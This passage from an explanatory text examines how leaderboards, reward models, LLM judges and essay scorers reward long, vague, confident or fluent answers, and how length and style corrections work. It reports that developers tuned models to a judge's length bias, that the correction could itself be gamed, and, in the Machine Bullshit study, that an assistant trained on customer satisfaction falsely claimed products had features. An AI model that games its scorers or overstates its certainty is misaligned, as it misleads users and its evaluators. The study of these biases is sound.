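Leaderboards face the same bias toward long answers, and some try to correct for it. AlpacaEval is an automatic ranking in which a model answers 805 instructions and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a fixed *baseline*, also GPT-4 Turbo. The model's score is its win rate, the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. The designers did not correct for length at first because people in their data had a similar preference for longer answers. But once developers began competing for places on the leaderboard, they could exploit the judge's preference in ways that human raters would probably have resisted.

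Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how easily a model could gain from length. They asked the same models to answer normally, as concisely as possible while keeping all necessary information, or with as much detail as possible. The table gives the win rates in per cent, before and after their correction for length.

| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Normal | Normal, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
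|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |

Before the correction, adding one sentence to the prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own normal answers from 50 to 64 per cent. Claude 2.1 normally scored below Mixtral, but could overtake Mixtral's normal answers by giving more detail.

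The correction asks what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. It uses a regression that extends the Bradley–Terry formula. For a model m, a baseline b and an instruction x, the probability that m wins is

σ[ (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) γₓ ],

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)) turns any number into a probability. The formula adds up three influences.

- θₘ − θ_b is the difference in strength between the two models.
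- Δ is the difference in length between the two answers and s its standard deviation. The function tanh flattens out for large values, so that the thousandth extra word counts for less than the first, and φ is the weight that the regression gives to length for this model.
- γₓ is the difficulty of the instruction, and ψₘ − ψ_b allows the two models to respond to difficulty differently.

Dubois and colleagues fit the formula to the judge's decisions, set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all 805 instructions. In an invented example, a model is half a point weaker than the baseline, its answers are one standard deviation longer, φ is 1 and the instruction term is zero. The judge prefers the model with probability σ(−0.5 + 0.76), or about 56 per cent. Without the length term, the probability falls to σ(−0.5), or about 38 per cent.

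On the real leaderboard, correcting for length could nearly eliminate a large gap between two models. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote answers a little over half as long as the baseline's and won 15.8 per cent of comparisons. A version of the open model Mistral from the company Snorkel wrote answers more than a quarter longer than the baseline's and won 34.9 per cent. With length held equal, their win rates were 30.2 per cent for GPT-4 and 30.0 per cent for Snorkel's model. GPT-4 rose 20 places and Snorkel's model fell eight. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with developers having tuned them to the judge's bias towards long answers.

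To check whether the new ranking was better, they compared it with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on the answers. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, an improvement that falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The comparison also only tests agreement with human taste, because Arena did not correct its votes for length at the time. If correcting for length brings the judge closer to the voters, the judge probably favoured long answers more than the voters did, though the voters may still have favoured them too much.

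The correction also created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut every answer to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression would then attribute the model's losses to its short answers and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to answers from GPT-4, the ordinary win rate was 3.7 per cent and the corrected one 25.9. They responded by penalising large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first and only the remainder to length. This lowered the manipulated score to 12.2 per cent, still more than three times the ordinary win rate.

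### Style terms on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The ranking comes from the Bradley–Terry formula, with a single strength β for each model in place of a reward for each answer. In August 2024 the research group that then ran the site added what it called style control, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes. The new formula for the probability that model A beats model B is

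σ[ β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ ].

The four z terms compare the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists. Each starts from the difference between the two answers' values, divided by the sum of those values. A gap of 20 tokens therefore gives 0.02 when the answers are 500 and 520 tokens long, but 0.33 when they are 20 and 40 tokens long. LMSYS then puts the four measures on a common scale so that it can compare their weights.

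Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the common scale is in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer that is one standard deviation ahead in length wins about 56 per cent of votes between equally strong models. This advantage is modest, but many models were so close together that it moved them several places. GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, dropped from 6th place to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from Anthropic, rose from 16th to 10th.

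Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. In late October 2026, the style-controlled version was the default view of the text ranking, according to *Chatbot Arena* by LLM Reference, an outside tracker. Scale AI, a data company with a rival ranking based on people's votes, describes its own style correction in its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

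Arena has also changed its corrections as it found new problems. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* explains that the search ranking went back to the plain formula by default in August 2025 because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary conversations in which it had unexpectedly offered the user two answers. These voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a term for each bias. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry formula partly because such terms are easy to add, according to its *FAQ*.

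### Whether the correction removes merit

A longer answer may be better because it contains more, but a regression on votes cannot distinguish useful content from padding. Suppose two models write equally good answers, except that model A adds a paragraph to half of its answers. A wins 70 per cent of votes with the extra paragraph and 50 per cent without it, so its overall win rate is 60 per cent. The regression attributes A's advantage to length and estimates that the two models would tie if their answers were equally long, whether the extra paragraph was useful or padding.

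The tie is the right result if the paragraph is filler, but if it is a worked example that helps users understand the answer, A deserved its 60 per cent and the correction was wrong to remove it. The votes and word counts are identical in both cases, so more votes of the same kind would not show which case is true.

When LMSYS's regression included formatting but not length, lists had a weight of 0.111. Adding length reduced this to 0.031. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for length, or for something that goes with length. The weight on length could be too high for the same reason, because the regression doesn't measure how informative an answer is.

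The designers accept much of this criticism. LMSYS describes its analysis as observational and warns that length may go together with quality, as when an answer to a reasoning question is longer and better because it sets out the steps. It said it hoped to run randomised trials. Dubois and colleagues instead defend their score as a measure of what the judge would prefer if the answers were equally long, and they list as a limitation the assumption that people want this comparison. They tested the score only on AlpacaEval, whose instructions are fairly simple and in English.

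That defence is reasonable for a developer who wants to know whether a new model is better or just wordier. It is less helpful to someone choosing a model to use, who will get answers at the length the model actually writes. In Dubois and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 Turbo still scored almost ten points lower when it kept its answers short, even after the correction. The correction may have been too weak, or the short answers may have left out something useful, and we can't tell which from the win rates alone.

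A randomised trial like the one with padded reviews at NeurIPS could separate the effect of padding from that of added content. Arena could add filler to randomly chosen answers and measure how many extra votes they get. Subtracting only that effect from the ranking would still credit models for longer answers that contain more information.

### What the correction leaves in

A correction also covers only the features that its designers choose, and their choice affects the result. One version of Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked 10th before any correction. Using the same votes, LMSYS ranked it 8th after correcting for length alone, 13th after correcting for formatting alone, and 10th after correcting for both.

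Developers can also move on to features that nobody has corrected for yet. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues noted that newer models on the site had become more emotionally expressive, and extended the formula to include emojis and the tone of the answer. The objection to correcting for length applies here too, because a positive tone may go together with good answers, as Arena acknowledges. Developers can also still use humour, flattery and anything else that voters like and the formula omits. Holmstrom and Milgrom's account of incentives would predict this shift to uncorrected features, since lowering the reward for one kind of effort makes the others more attractive.

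In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 on the Arena chatbot leaderboard. Arena complained that Meta should have made clear it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of its model comparisons, added the version Meta had released to the leaderboard, and tightened its rules.

Correcting for style cannot remove the effect of selection either. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticises private testing on Arena and the selective reporting of results. A company that tests ten variants and releases the one with the best score benefits partly from luck and partly from learning which style of writing visitors prefer. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows companies to test several unreleased variants under anonymous names. If a company releases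 one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. The new votes should remove most of the luck, but not the advantage from matching visitors' preferences, because the new voters have the same tastes.

Arena has since begun to use evidence other than votes. In June 2026 it started ranking *agents*, models that carry out longer tasks with tools. The ranking draws on what users do, such as whether they download the resulting file, ask for another attempt or correct the model. Padding an answer is less likely to lead to a download than to a favourable vote. But measures of behaviour can also be flawed. Until September 2026, one of Arena's scores measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and one that made none earned nothing. Arena now counts every turn of the conversation that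 it can judge.

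## Vague and hedged answers: when raters reward them and when they punish them

Length is easy to count, so leaderboard designers can try to correct for it. Vagueness and hedging are harder to measure, and the evidence on whether raters like them looks contradictory. In some studies, raters gave high marks to text that made almost no definite claims. In others, they marked answers down for expressing any doubt. Much of the contradiction disappears once we separate the kinds of wording that people call "hedging" and consider what each scorer can check.

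### Doubt, evasion and vagueness

Suppose a reviewer has read a proof and thinks it probably contains an error. She could write any of these sentences.

- "I am about 70 per cent sure that Lemma 3 fails when n is odd." This is *calibrated* uncertainty if she is right about 70 per cent of the time when she says so.
- "It could be argued that Lemma 3 may not hold in some cases." This is *evasive* qualification if she would write the same words whether she was 20 or 95 per cent sure. Whatever happens to the lemma, nobody can show that she was wrong.
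- "The theory has weaknesses." This is *vague*. It fits so many papers that it says little about this one, although it expresses no doubt at all.

Vagueness and doubt can therefore vary independently. "The theory definitely has weaknesses" is vague and certain, while the remark about 70 per cent is specific and doubtful. An editor can tell how specific or tentative a sentence is by reading it, but to judge whether the doubt is calibrated, she needs a record of how often the reviewer's claims turned out to be right.

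The editor also learns more from some of the sentences than from others. Suppose that 5 per cent of papers have an error like the one in Lemma 3 and 95 per cent have some weakness in the theory. An editor who learns for certain that the lemma fails gains 4.3 bits by the logarithmic score described earlier. If she moves from 5 to 70 per cent because a calibrated reviewer reports that probability, she gains 2.2 bits on average. She gains 0.07 bits from learning that the theory has weaknesses.

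### When the vague claim is the safe one

Take a scorer who deducts points for errors he notices but has no way to measure how specific a claim is. He deducts k points per error and notices a false claim with probability d. The specific claim is true with probability p and the vague one with probability q. Since the vague claim is true whenever the specific one is, q is at least as large as p. The writer expects to lose

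kd(1 − p) with the specific claim and kd(1 − q) with the vague one,

so the vague claim is better by kd(q − p). With a deduction of 2 points, an even chance that the scorer notices, p = 0.70 and q = 0.95, the specific claim costs 0.30 points on average and the vague one 0.05. The vague claim is safer whenever the specific one is more likely to be wrong and the scorer might find out.

A bonus for specific claims can reverse this, but too large a bonus would reward made-up ones. A reviewer who makes up an error has perhaps a 5 per cent chance of being right, and expects to lose 0.95 points. In this example, with any bonus between 0.25 and 0.90 points, the honest reviewer would name the lemma and the idle one would keep to her vague remark. If the scorer noticed only one false claim in ten, the bonus would have to lie between 0.05 and 0.18 points, a narrow range for someone who has to guess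 all these numbers.

A classroom experiment shows how well vague text can do with readers who check only whether it is true. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer warned that personality assessments often use terms so general that they apply to everyone. He compared this to saying that an animal has two eyes, which doesn't help tell one vertebrate from another. *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment*, a literature review by Dickson and Kelly, reports that he gave every student in his introductory psychology class the same personality sketch, taken largely from an astrology book. On a scale of 0 to 5, the students rated its accuracy 4.3 on average. Only five rated it below 4, and none rated it below 2.

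Since every student received the same text, it carried no information about how one student differed from another. The students may still have been right to rate it highly, because Forer asked them to rate accuracy, and it is accurate to tell a reader that he is sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved. The experiment shows that a vague text can get close to full marks, but it cannot show that people prefer vague descriptions to specific ones, because it did not include a specific sketch for comparison.

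### Paired answers that differ in vagueness

A direct comparison needs pairs of answers that differ in one feature and as little else as possible. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, produced such pairs with GPT-4o. The model rewrote an answer to make it vaguer, then rewrote the vague version to make it precise again. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any quirks from rewriting would appear in both. For example, a specific answer about the benefits of exercise might explain how it reduces fat around the organs and so lowers the risk of diabetes, while a vague one might say that exercise helps with weight and supports health.

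Four reward models scored pairs of answers to 100 questions, most of them about research on language processing, and gave the vague version the higher score in about 61 per cent of cases. They disagreed with the majority of three human labellers on more than half of the pairs. Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also chose vague answers more often than the humans did. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest the same explanation as the one above, that vague statements are harder to prove false, so raters may have penalised them less in the training data.

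The human ratings in this comparison are weak evidence. The questions needed expert knowledge, so the researchers did the labelling themselves. They knew what they were looking for and may have recognised the version they had designed to be worse. The two versions also differed in more than vagueness. The researchers asked GPT-4o for a vague answer that touched briefly on many aspects of the topic and a precise one that went deeper into a single aspect, so someone who wanted an overview could reasonably prefer the vague one.

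Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on 1,500 extra pairs in which the wordy, vague or jargon-filled answer always lost. This reduced the share of vague answers chosen from about 61 to 38.5 per cent, but lowered the models' scores on a general test of reward models by roughly 0.9 per cent. Training can therefore reduce a reward model's bias towards vague answers, at least for rewrites of the same kind.

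### Right-or-wrong grading makes guessing pay

A grader with an answer key gives no points for vague answers. If the question asks for a birthday, "sometime in autumn" earns nothing even when it is true. Admitting ignorance also earns nothing, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this helps explain why language models confidently state falsehoods.

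If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, a model whose answer has probability p of being right earns p points on average. Guessing therefore never scores worse than saying "I don't know". For example, guessing a random date for somebody's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero.

A model can rank higher by guessing when a test gives no credit for "I don't know". Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. One answers "I don't know" to the rest and scores 60. The other guesses at the remaining 40, gets 4 right, and scores 64, although 36 of its 100 answers are false. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide an admission of ignorance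 might still rank below a passable answer with invented facts in it.

They propose to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a level of confidence that the test states in its instructions. Answering then beats silence if

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) > 0,

which simplifies to p > t. For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, for t = 0.75 it is 3 (the paper prints 2, which does not fit its own formula), and for t = 0.9 it is 9. With the penalty at 3, a model that is 70 per cent sure expects to lose 0.2 points by answering, and one that is 80 per cent sure expects to gain 0.2. In the example with 100 questions, even a penalty of 1 point leaves the guesser with 28 points and the honest model with 60.

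Some national examinations have long used such penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Stating the threshold matters because whether a model should answer at 70 per cent confidence depends on the penalty for an error. The choice of the threshold t is somewhat arbitrary, as Kalai and colleagues accept. The scheme also needs an answer key, which editors of peer reviews don't have.

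### When a hedged answer pays

This threshold determines only whether someone should answer, but people usually express doubt in degrees. A grader who wants honest hedges can let writers choose how many points they stand to gain or lose. In the invented scheme below, a plain answer earns 1 point if right and loses 3 if wrong. An answer that starts with "probably" earns half a point if right and loses half a point if wrong, and "I don't know" scores zero.

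| Writer's confidence | Plain answer | "Probably" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −1.4 | −0.1 | **0** |
| 70% | −0.2 | **+0.2** | 0 |
| 90% | **+0.6** | +0.4 | 0 |

The writer does best to stay silent when her confidence is below 50 per cent, hedge when it is between 50 and 83 per cent, and answer plainly when it is higher. The reader can then infer from her response which range she is in. If the grader added more degrees of doubt, each with its own reward and penalty, the scheme would come closer to a proper scoring rule.

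Other scoring rules make hedges uninformative about the writer's confidence. If a grader gives hedged answers full credit when they are right and no penalty when they are wrong, writers lose nothing by hedging, so they will all add "probably" to every answer. If the grader treats a hedged right answer as no answer, nobody will hedge. If the grader ignores the hedge and scores only the answer, writers have no reason to use "probably" honestly or to avoid it.

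### Raters who go by tone

Real raters notice fewer errors when the writer sounds sure, whereas the derivation about vague claims assumed a scorer who notices them at a fixed rate. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A hidden instruction told the models to be either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers, who were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google, then marked factual errors. The researchers also checked a sample themselves. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused to do the task.

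| Tone of the answers | With factual errors, according to crowdworkers | With factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the most errors in the cautious answers, which had the fewest. In the assertive answers, which had the most, they reported errors at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate. A deduction for noticed errors would therefore have penalised the cautious writer more than three times as heavily as the assertive one.

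The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so their column is less precise than it looks. The gap between 20.3 and 24.6 per cent is two or three answers. The crowdworkers' column comes from a much larger sample. The researchers also noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with the overall quality score, though good answers may simply sound more assertive. In a separate part of the study, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score more than any other error, while factual errors lowered it much less. Raters who score this way give models roughly the same incentive as right-or-wrong grading does, which is to give some answer rather than none.

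Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the same tendency in human preference data used to train a public reward model. Annotators slightly disliked stated doubt. Phrases expressing it appeared in 5.02 per cent of the texts they rejected and 4.47 per cent of those they chose, so they chose a text with such a phrase about 47 per cent of the time. They did not favour stated confidence, since expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts.

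Even this small dislike of hedging may be partly reasonable. Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from 2023 and earlier to answer multiple-choice questions and express their confidence. Of the answers that expressed certainty, 53 per cent were right, compared with 32 per cent of those that expressed doubt. If hedged texts in the preference data were also wrong more often, annotators who rejected them were sometimes rejecting wrong answers.

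### How reward models and LLM judges treat doubt

The reward model trained on these preferences penalised doubt much more than the annotators did. Zhou and colleagues tested it on questions about capital cities, with replies that expressed different levels of confidence. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, replies with words such as "I'm certain" 0.82, and hedged replies −1.86. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap means that the plain reply would beat the hedged one more than 99 per cent of the time. The comparison with 47 per cent is rough, since a hedge makes up far more of a one-line reply than of a long answer. But reward models similarly exaggerated a mild human preference for length.

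Newer reward models are still biased against hedged answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) added expressions of uncertainty to the start of answers and measured how the scores changed. Given two wrong answers, every model tested significantly preferred the unhedged one. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in picking it fell by 22.6 per cent on average. The paper's correction method reduced the bias in every model. The corrected models preferred hedged answers more often overall, and more strongly on questions where their own uncertainty was high.

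Judges who have the correct answer in front of them may behave differently. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), LLM judges were biased against answers with phrases that signal how sure the writer is. Human judges who compared 100 answers with a reference answer showed no such bias and judged by correctness. A sample of 100 could easily be too small to reveal a bias as small as the one in the preference data, but the result still fits the idea that raters rely on tone mainly when they cannot check the content.

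Readers who act on an answer and then learn whether it was right have the best reason to value calibrated doubt. Zhou and colleagues also tested such readers in a trivia game. Participants saw an answer from an imaginary AI agent and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for looking it up. Half the agent's answers were wrong. When the agent sounded sure of every right answer and doubtful about every wrong one, its wording carried one bit per question, enough to tell right answers from wrong ones, and participants made the correct choice 97 per cent of the time.

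Another group saw the agent confidently give five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. They chose correctly 76 per cent of the time in those rounds and only 86 per cent in the next 30, even though the agent's wording was reliable again. A third group saw the agent hedge five right answers. Their accuracy fell further at first, to 66 per cent, but recovered to 98 per cent. Each group had only 25 people, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude careless ones. If the difference is real, false confidence does more lasting damage than false doubt, which is the reverse of how the reward models scored them.

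In a version of the game without feedback, participants relied on plain statements nearly 90 per cent of the time, about as often as on statements with "I'm sure". A model that learns to drop its hedges therefore sounds certain to its readers even without phrases like "I'm sure".

### Training on user satisfaction

The studies above tested scorers, whereas *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined what models wrote after training on a preference reward. It found an increase in both evasive and overconfident language. In the main setting, an assistant helps a customer choose a product in a simulated shop. Training raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80 per cent. It also raised the frequency of *weasel words* (phrases such as "many experts say" that avoid a definite commitment) by 26.8 per cent and of *empty rhetoric* (fluent text with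 no substance) by 39.8 per cent. On two other sets of prompts, about general advice and politics, the increases were between 6 and 10 per cent.

After training, the assistant also said far less often that it did not know. The researchers gave it information that the product had the feature the customer wanted, information that the product lacked the feature, or no information. With no information, the version based on Llama-3-8b said that it did not know in 62.3 per cent of cases before training and 9.7 per cent afterwards. After training, it claimed in 84.5 per cent of these cases that the product had the feature. When it had information that the product lacked the feature, it made the same claim in 67.9 per cent of cases, up from 11.8 per cent before training.

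Liang and colleagues' figures also show how much less informative training made the assistant's statements. The three situations were equally common, so a perfectly honest assistant's statements would have shared 1.58 bits of information with what it knew. The published percentages imply 0.47 bits before training and 0.11 after. The loss came mostly from what the assistant chose to report. It had not become much more confused about the products, and its estimated beliefs changed less than its claims did.

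The evidence on false claims is stronger than the evidence on weasel words, because the researchers knew the truth about every product but relied on an LLM judge to identify weasel words. People who labelled the same kinds of language barely agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was between 0.03 and 0.18), although the judge matched the majority of human labels in 70 to 90 per cent of cases. A count of weasel words also cannot separate an evasive "may" from a calibrated one. The increase does not show that customers liked the weasel words themselves, which may have been a by-product of the sales talk.

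After training, false or unsupported claims made customers' purchases significantly worse, as did true statements that the assistant selected to mislead. Weasel words and empty rhetoric had no significant effect.

### Which scorer rewards what

The direction of the bias depends on what the scorer can check and on whether errors cost anything.

| Scorer | Vague claims | Stated doubt | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
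| Answer key, no penalty for errors | Earn nothing | Earns nothing, so guessing pays | Derivation by Kalai and colleagues |
| Answer key, penalty of t/(1 − t) | Earn nothing | "I don't know" pays below confidence t | Derivation by Kalai and colleagues |
| Person asked only whether a text is accurate | Score highly | No evidence | Forer |
| Person rating answers without an answer key | Little evidence | Loses, by a small margin in preference data | Hosking and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues |
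| Person with a reference answer | No evidence | Makes no clear difference | *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* |
| Reward model trained on preferences | Win somewhat more often than not | Loses heavily | Bharadwaj and colleagues; *One Bias After Another*; Zhou and colleagues |
| Reader who acts on the answer and sees the result | No evidence | Useful when calibrated | Zhou and colleagues |

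The reward models' two preferences are compatible, because an answer can be vague without expressing doubt. A writer seeking a high score would cover many aspects of the topic in general terms and sound sure of all of it. "The theory definitely has weaknesses" would score well. The reviewer who is 70 per cent sure about Lemma 3 would lose points for being specific and more points for admitting her doubt.

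## Fluent writing as a sign of effort: graded essays, job applications and manuscripts

Readers who cannot check a text often judge it by how well it is written. This is reasonable as long as writing well takes effort that careless people won't make. Teachers, employers and journal editors have all relied on this. Automated essay scoring turned this habit into a formula, which made it easy to test.

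### High scores for nonsense

Ellis Batten Page developed automated essay scoring in the 1960s. He distinguished what a grader wants to know, such as how aptly a student chooses words, from a measurable proxy, such as the share of words not on a list of common words. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) reports that commercial scorers still relied largely on such proxies fifty years later. One was e-rater, the scorer of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, an American exam for graduate school. It measured vocabulary by how long and rare the words were, and organisation and development by the number of parts in an essay and their average length. Its developers weighted its measures to match human graders' scores as closely as possible.

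But a student can produce the proxy without the quality it is meant to indicate. Perelman compares this to a house with a large library. The owner is probably well read, but an interior decorator may have bought the books by the foot.

In 2014, Perelman and three students built BABEL, a program that takes up to three keywords and generates a meaningless essay full of long, rare words. The commercial scorer e-rater gave 6 out of 6 to an essay containing the claim that "theatre constitutes both a generous atelier and a scrofulous contradiction". Perelman submitted 38 such essays to a paid practice site for the GRE. All scored at least 4, and 16 scored 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the site's limit. Education Week (2014) reported that another commercial scorer gave a BABEL essay 5.4 out of 6, which put it in the 90th percentile.

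Researchers at ETS responded with a filter, described in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). They generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays and confirmed that e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. E-rater added up the features of good writing but did not check whether any student would write like that. On its measure of sophisticated vocabulary, the BABEL essays and the students' essays did not overlap. A classifier trained on e-rater's own features therefore separated 21,851 BABEL essays from 19,409 real ones without error. Among 434,656 further student essays, it flagged only 90 (the abstract gives 76, the figure for one exam task alone), and human graders had given all but one of these the lowest score or no score.

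Perelman objected that the filter solved a problem that did not exist, because no student can run BABEL in an exam hall. Students can, however, memorise long words and stock passages, and he doubted that the filter would catch this material. The evidence on whether memorising it raises scores is mixed. In an earlier ETS experiment, researchers replaced up to 5 per cent of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80 to 90 per cent of the e-rater scores stayed the same. But e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human graders did. ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools, which teach students to memorise large chunks of text, might be one reason.

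### How current scorers fare

Two of the neural networks that followed also gave credit to a BABEL essay, scoring it 22 and 18 out of 30 in *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (2020). Scorers based on LLMs can do much better, at least when their designers try to make them ignore style. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested a system that scores students' answers about how they would handle a difficult situation at work or in a group. GPT-5 models look for features such as collaboration, and a regression turns these into a score from 1 to 5. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 answers and had the system score them again.

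| Change to the answers | Average words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 107 | 2.82 |
| Scenario restated at the end | 96 | 3.12 |
| Stock sentence added | 66 | 3.28 |
| Rewritten in very simple language | 42 | 2.89 |
| Rewritten in complex language | 49 | 3.22 |

Repeating the answer lowered the score, whereas under an older system that Walsh and Ivan cite, it raised the score by 0.93 points on a six-point scale. Restating the scenario gained nothing, although similar padding had impressed the evaluators at NeurIPS. A stock sentence promising to be respectful and non-judgmental helped slightly. The sentence would fit almost any scenario, so it is weak evidence of how the student would handle this one, but a scorer that checks for respectful behaviour will tend to count it.

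Both researchers work for the company that administers the test, and they studied only one system. Their results show that a scorer can resist padding, but other LLM graders may be less reliable. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT and Llama models without special training agreed only weakly with human graders. The models tended to give short or underdeveloped essays higher scores than people did, so they did not simply reward length. According to *AI as Essay Grader*, a summary from the Technical University of Munich, GPT-4 tended to reward polished language and neat formatting, while teachers paid more attention to the logic of the plot. The newer o1 model behaved more like the teachers. When a blogger showed ChatGPT a BABEL passage, its reply called the meaning unclear but also praised the text's "strong philosophical ambition" (Curmudgucation,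 *ChatGPT vs. BABEL*).

A scorer that follows the meaning of a text can mark down nonsense, but a student can now have a language model write a sensible, well-organised essay on the topic. The scorer cannot tell from the essay alone how much of the thinking the student did.

### When good prose separates good candidates from poor ones

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained how an action can reveal a quality that nobody can observe directly. His main example was education, but the same reasoning applies to a job application, where the letter is a *costly signal*. (Others can see a costly signal, unlike a reviewer's signal, which is private.) The letter separates good candidates from poor ones only if writing it is worth the effort for good candidates but not for poor ones.

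Suppose that half the applicants for programming jobs are able and half are weak. A tailored letter responds to the details of the job post. An able applicant quickly sees what the job requires, so she spends 2 dollars' worth of time on the letter. A weak applicant needs much longer and spends 8 dollars' worth. As long as employers take a tailored letter as a sign of ability, sending one raises an applicant's expected earnings by 5 dollars.

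| | Cost to able applicant | Her net gain | Cost to weak applicant | His net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter written by hand | $2.00 | +$3.00 | $8.00 | −$3.00 |
| Costs halved | $1.00 | +$4.00 | $4.00 | +$1.00 |
| Letter written by a language model | $0.05 | +$4.95 | $0.05 | +$4.95 |

When applicants write by hand, only the able ones tailor their letters, so an employer can tell the two groups apart and the letter carries one bit of information about the applicant. When applicants use a language model, they all send tailored letters, and the letter no longer carries any information about the applicant. Once employers notice, they will stop paying the extra 5 dollars for a tailored letter.

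The signal can fail before the cost of writing falls to zero. In the middle row, a weak applicant still pays four times as much as an able one, but he now gains by writing, so the letter no longer separates them. This happens as soon as his cost drops below 5 dollars. Effort alone is not enough either, because a letter that cost everyone 2 dollars would never have separated weak applicants from able ones.

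### Tailored letters on Freelancer.com

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) looked for this pattern on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short letter. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs, mostly worth 30 to 250 dollars, and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in April 2023 the platform introduced its own tool for writing applications. Unlike the employers, the researchers could see who had used the platform's tool.

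To measure tailoring, they had an LLM answer nine questions about each letter, with 0, 1 or 2 points for each answer. Five questions asked whether the letter was tailored, for example whether the applicant had read the details of the post and understood the goal of the task. The other four concerned general quality, such as relevant experience, clear English and a professional tone. The total score is

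s = (18/28) × (2 × tailoring points + general points),

which runs from 0 to 18. A polished letter with no tailoring scores at most 5.1. To catch letters that only looked tailored, the researchers set the tailoring points to zero if the applicant had sent almost the same text to another employer. On a small sample, the LLM's scores differed from a human reader's no more than two readers' scores differed from each other.

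They also measured effort as the time between an applicant's first click on the job post and the application. Before ChatGPT, this averaged about a minute and a half. The same freelancer's letters scored higher for tailoring when she spent longer on them, so differences between good and bad writers don't fully explain the link between time and tailoring.

| Observed on the platform | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
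|---|---|---|
| Average letter score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as a one-standard-deviation better letter | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star job per extra point of letter score | 1.6 percentage points | 0.3 points (not significant) |
| Rise in that chance when an applicant spends twice as long | 3.5 percentage points | 3.2 points |

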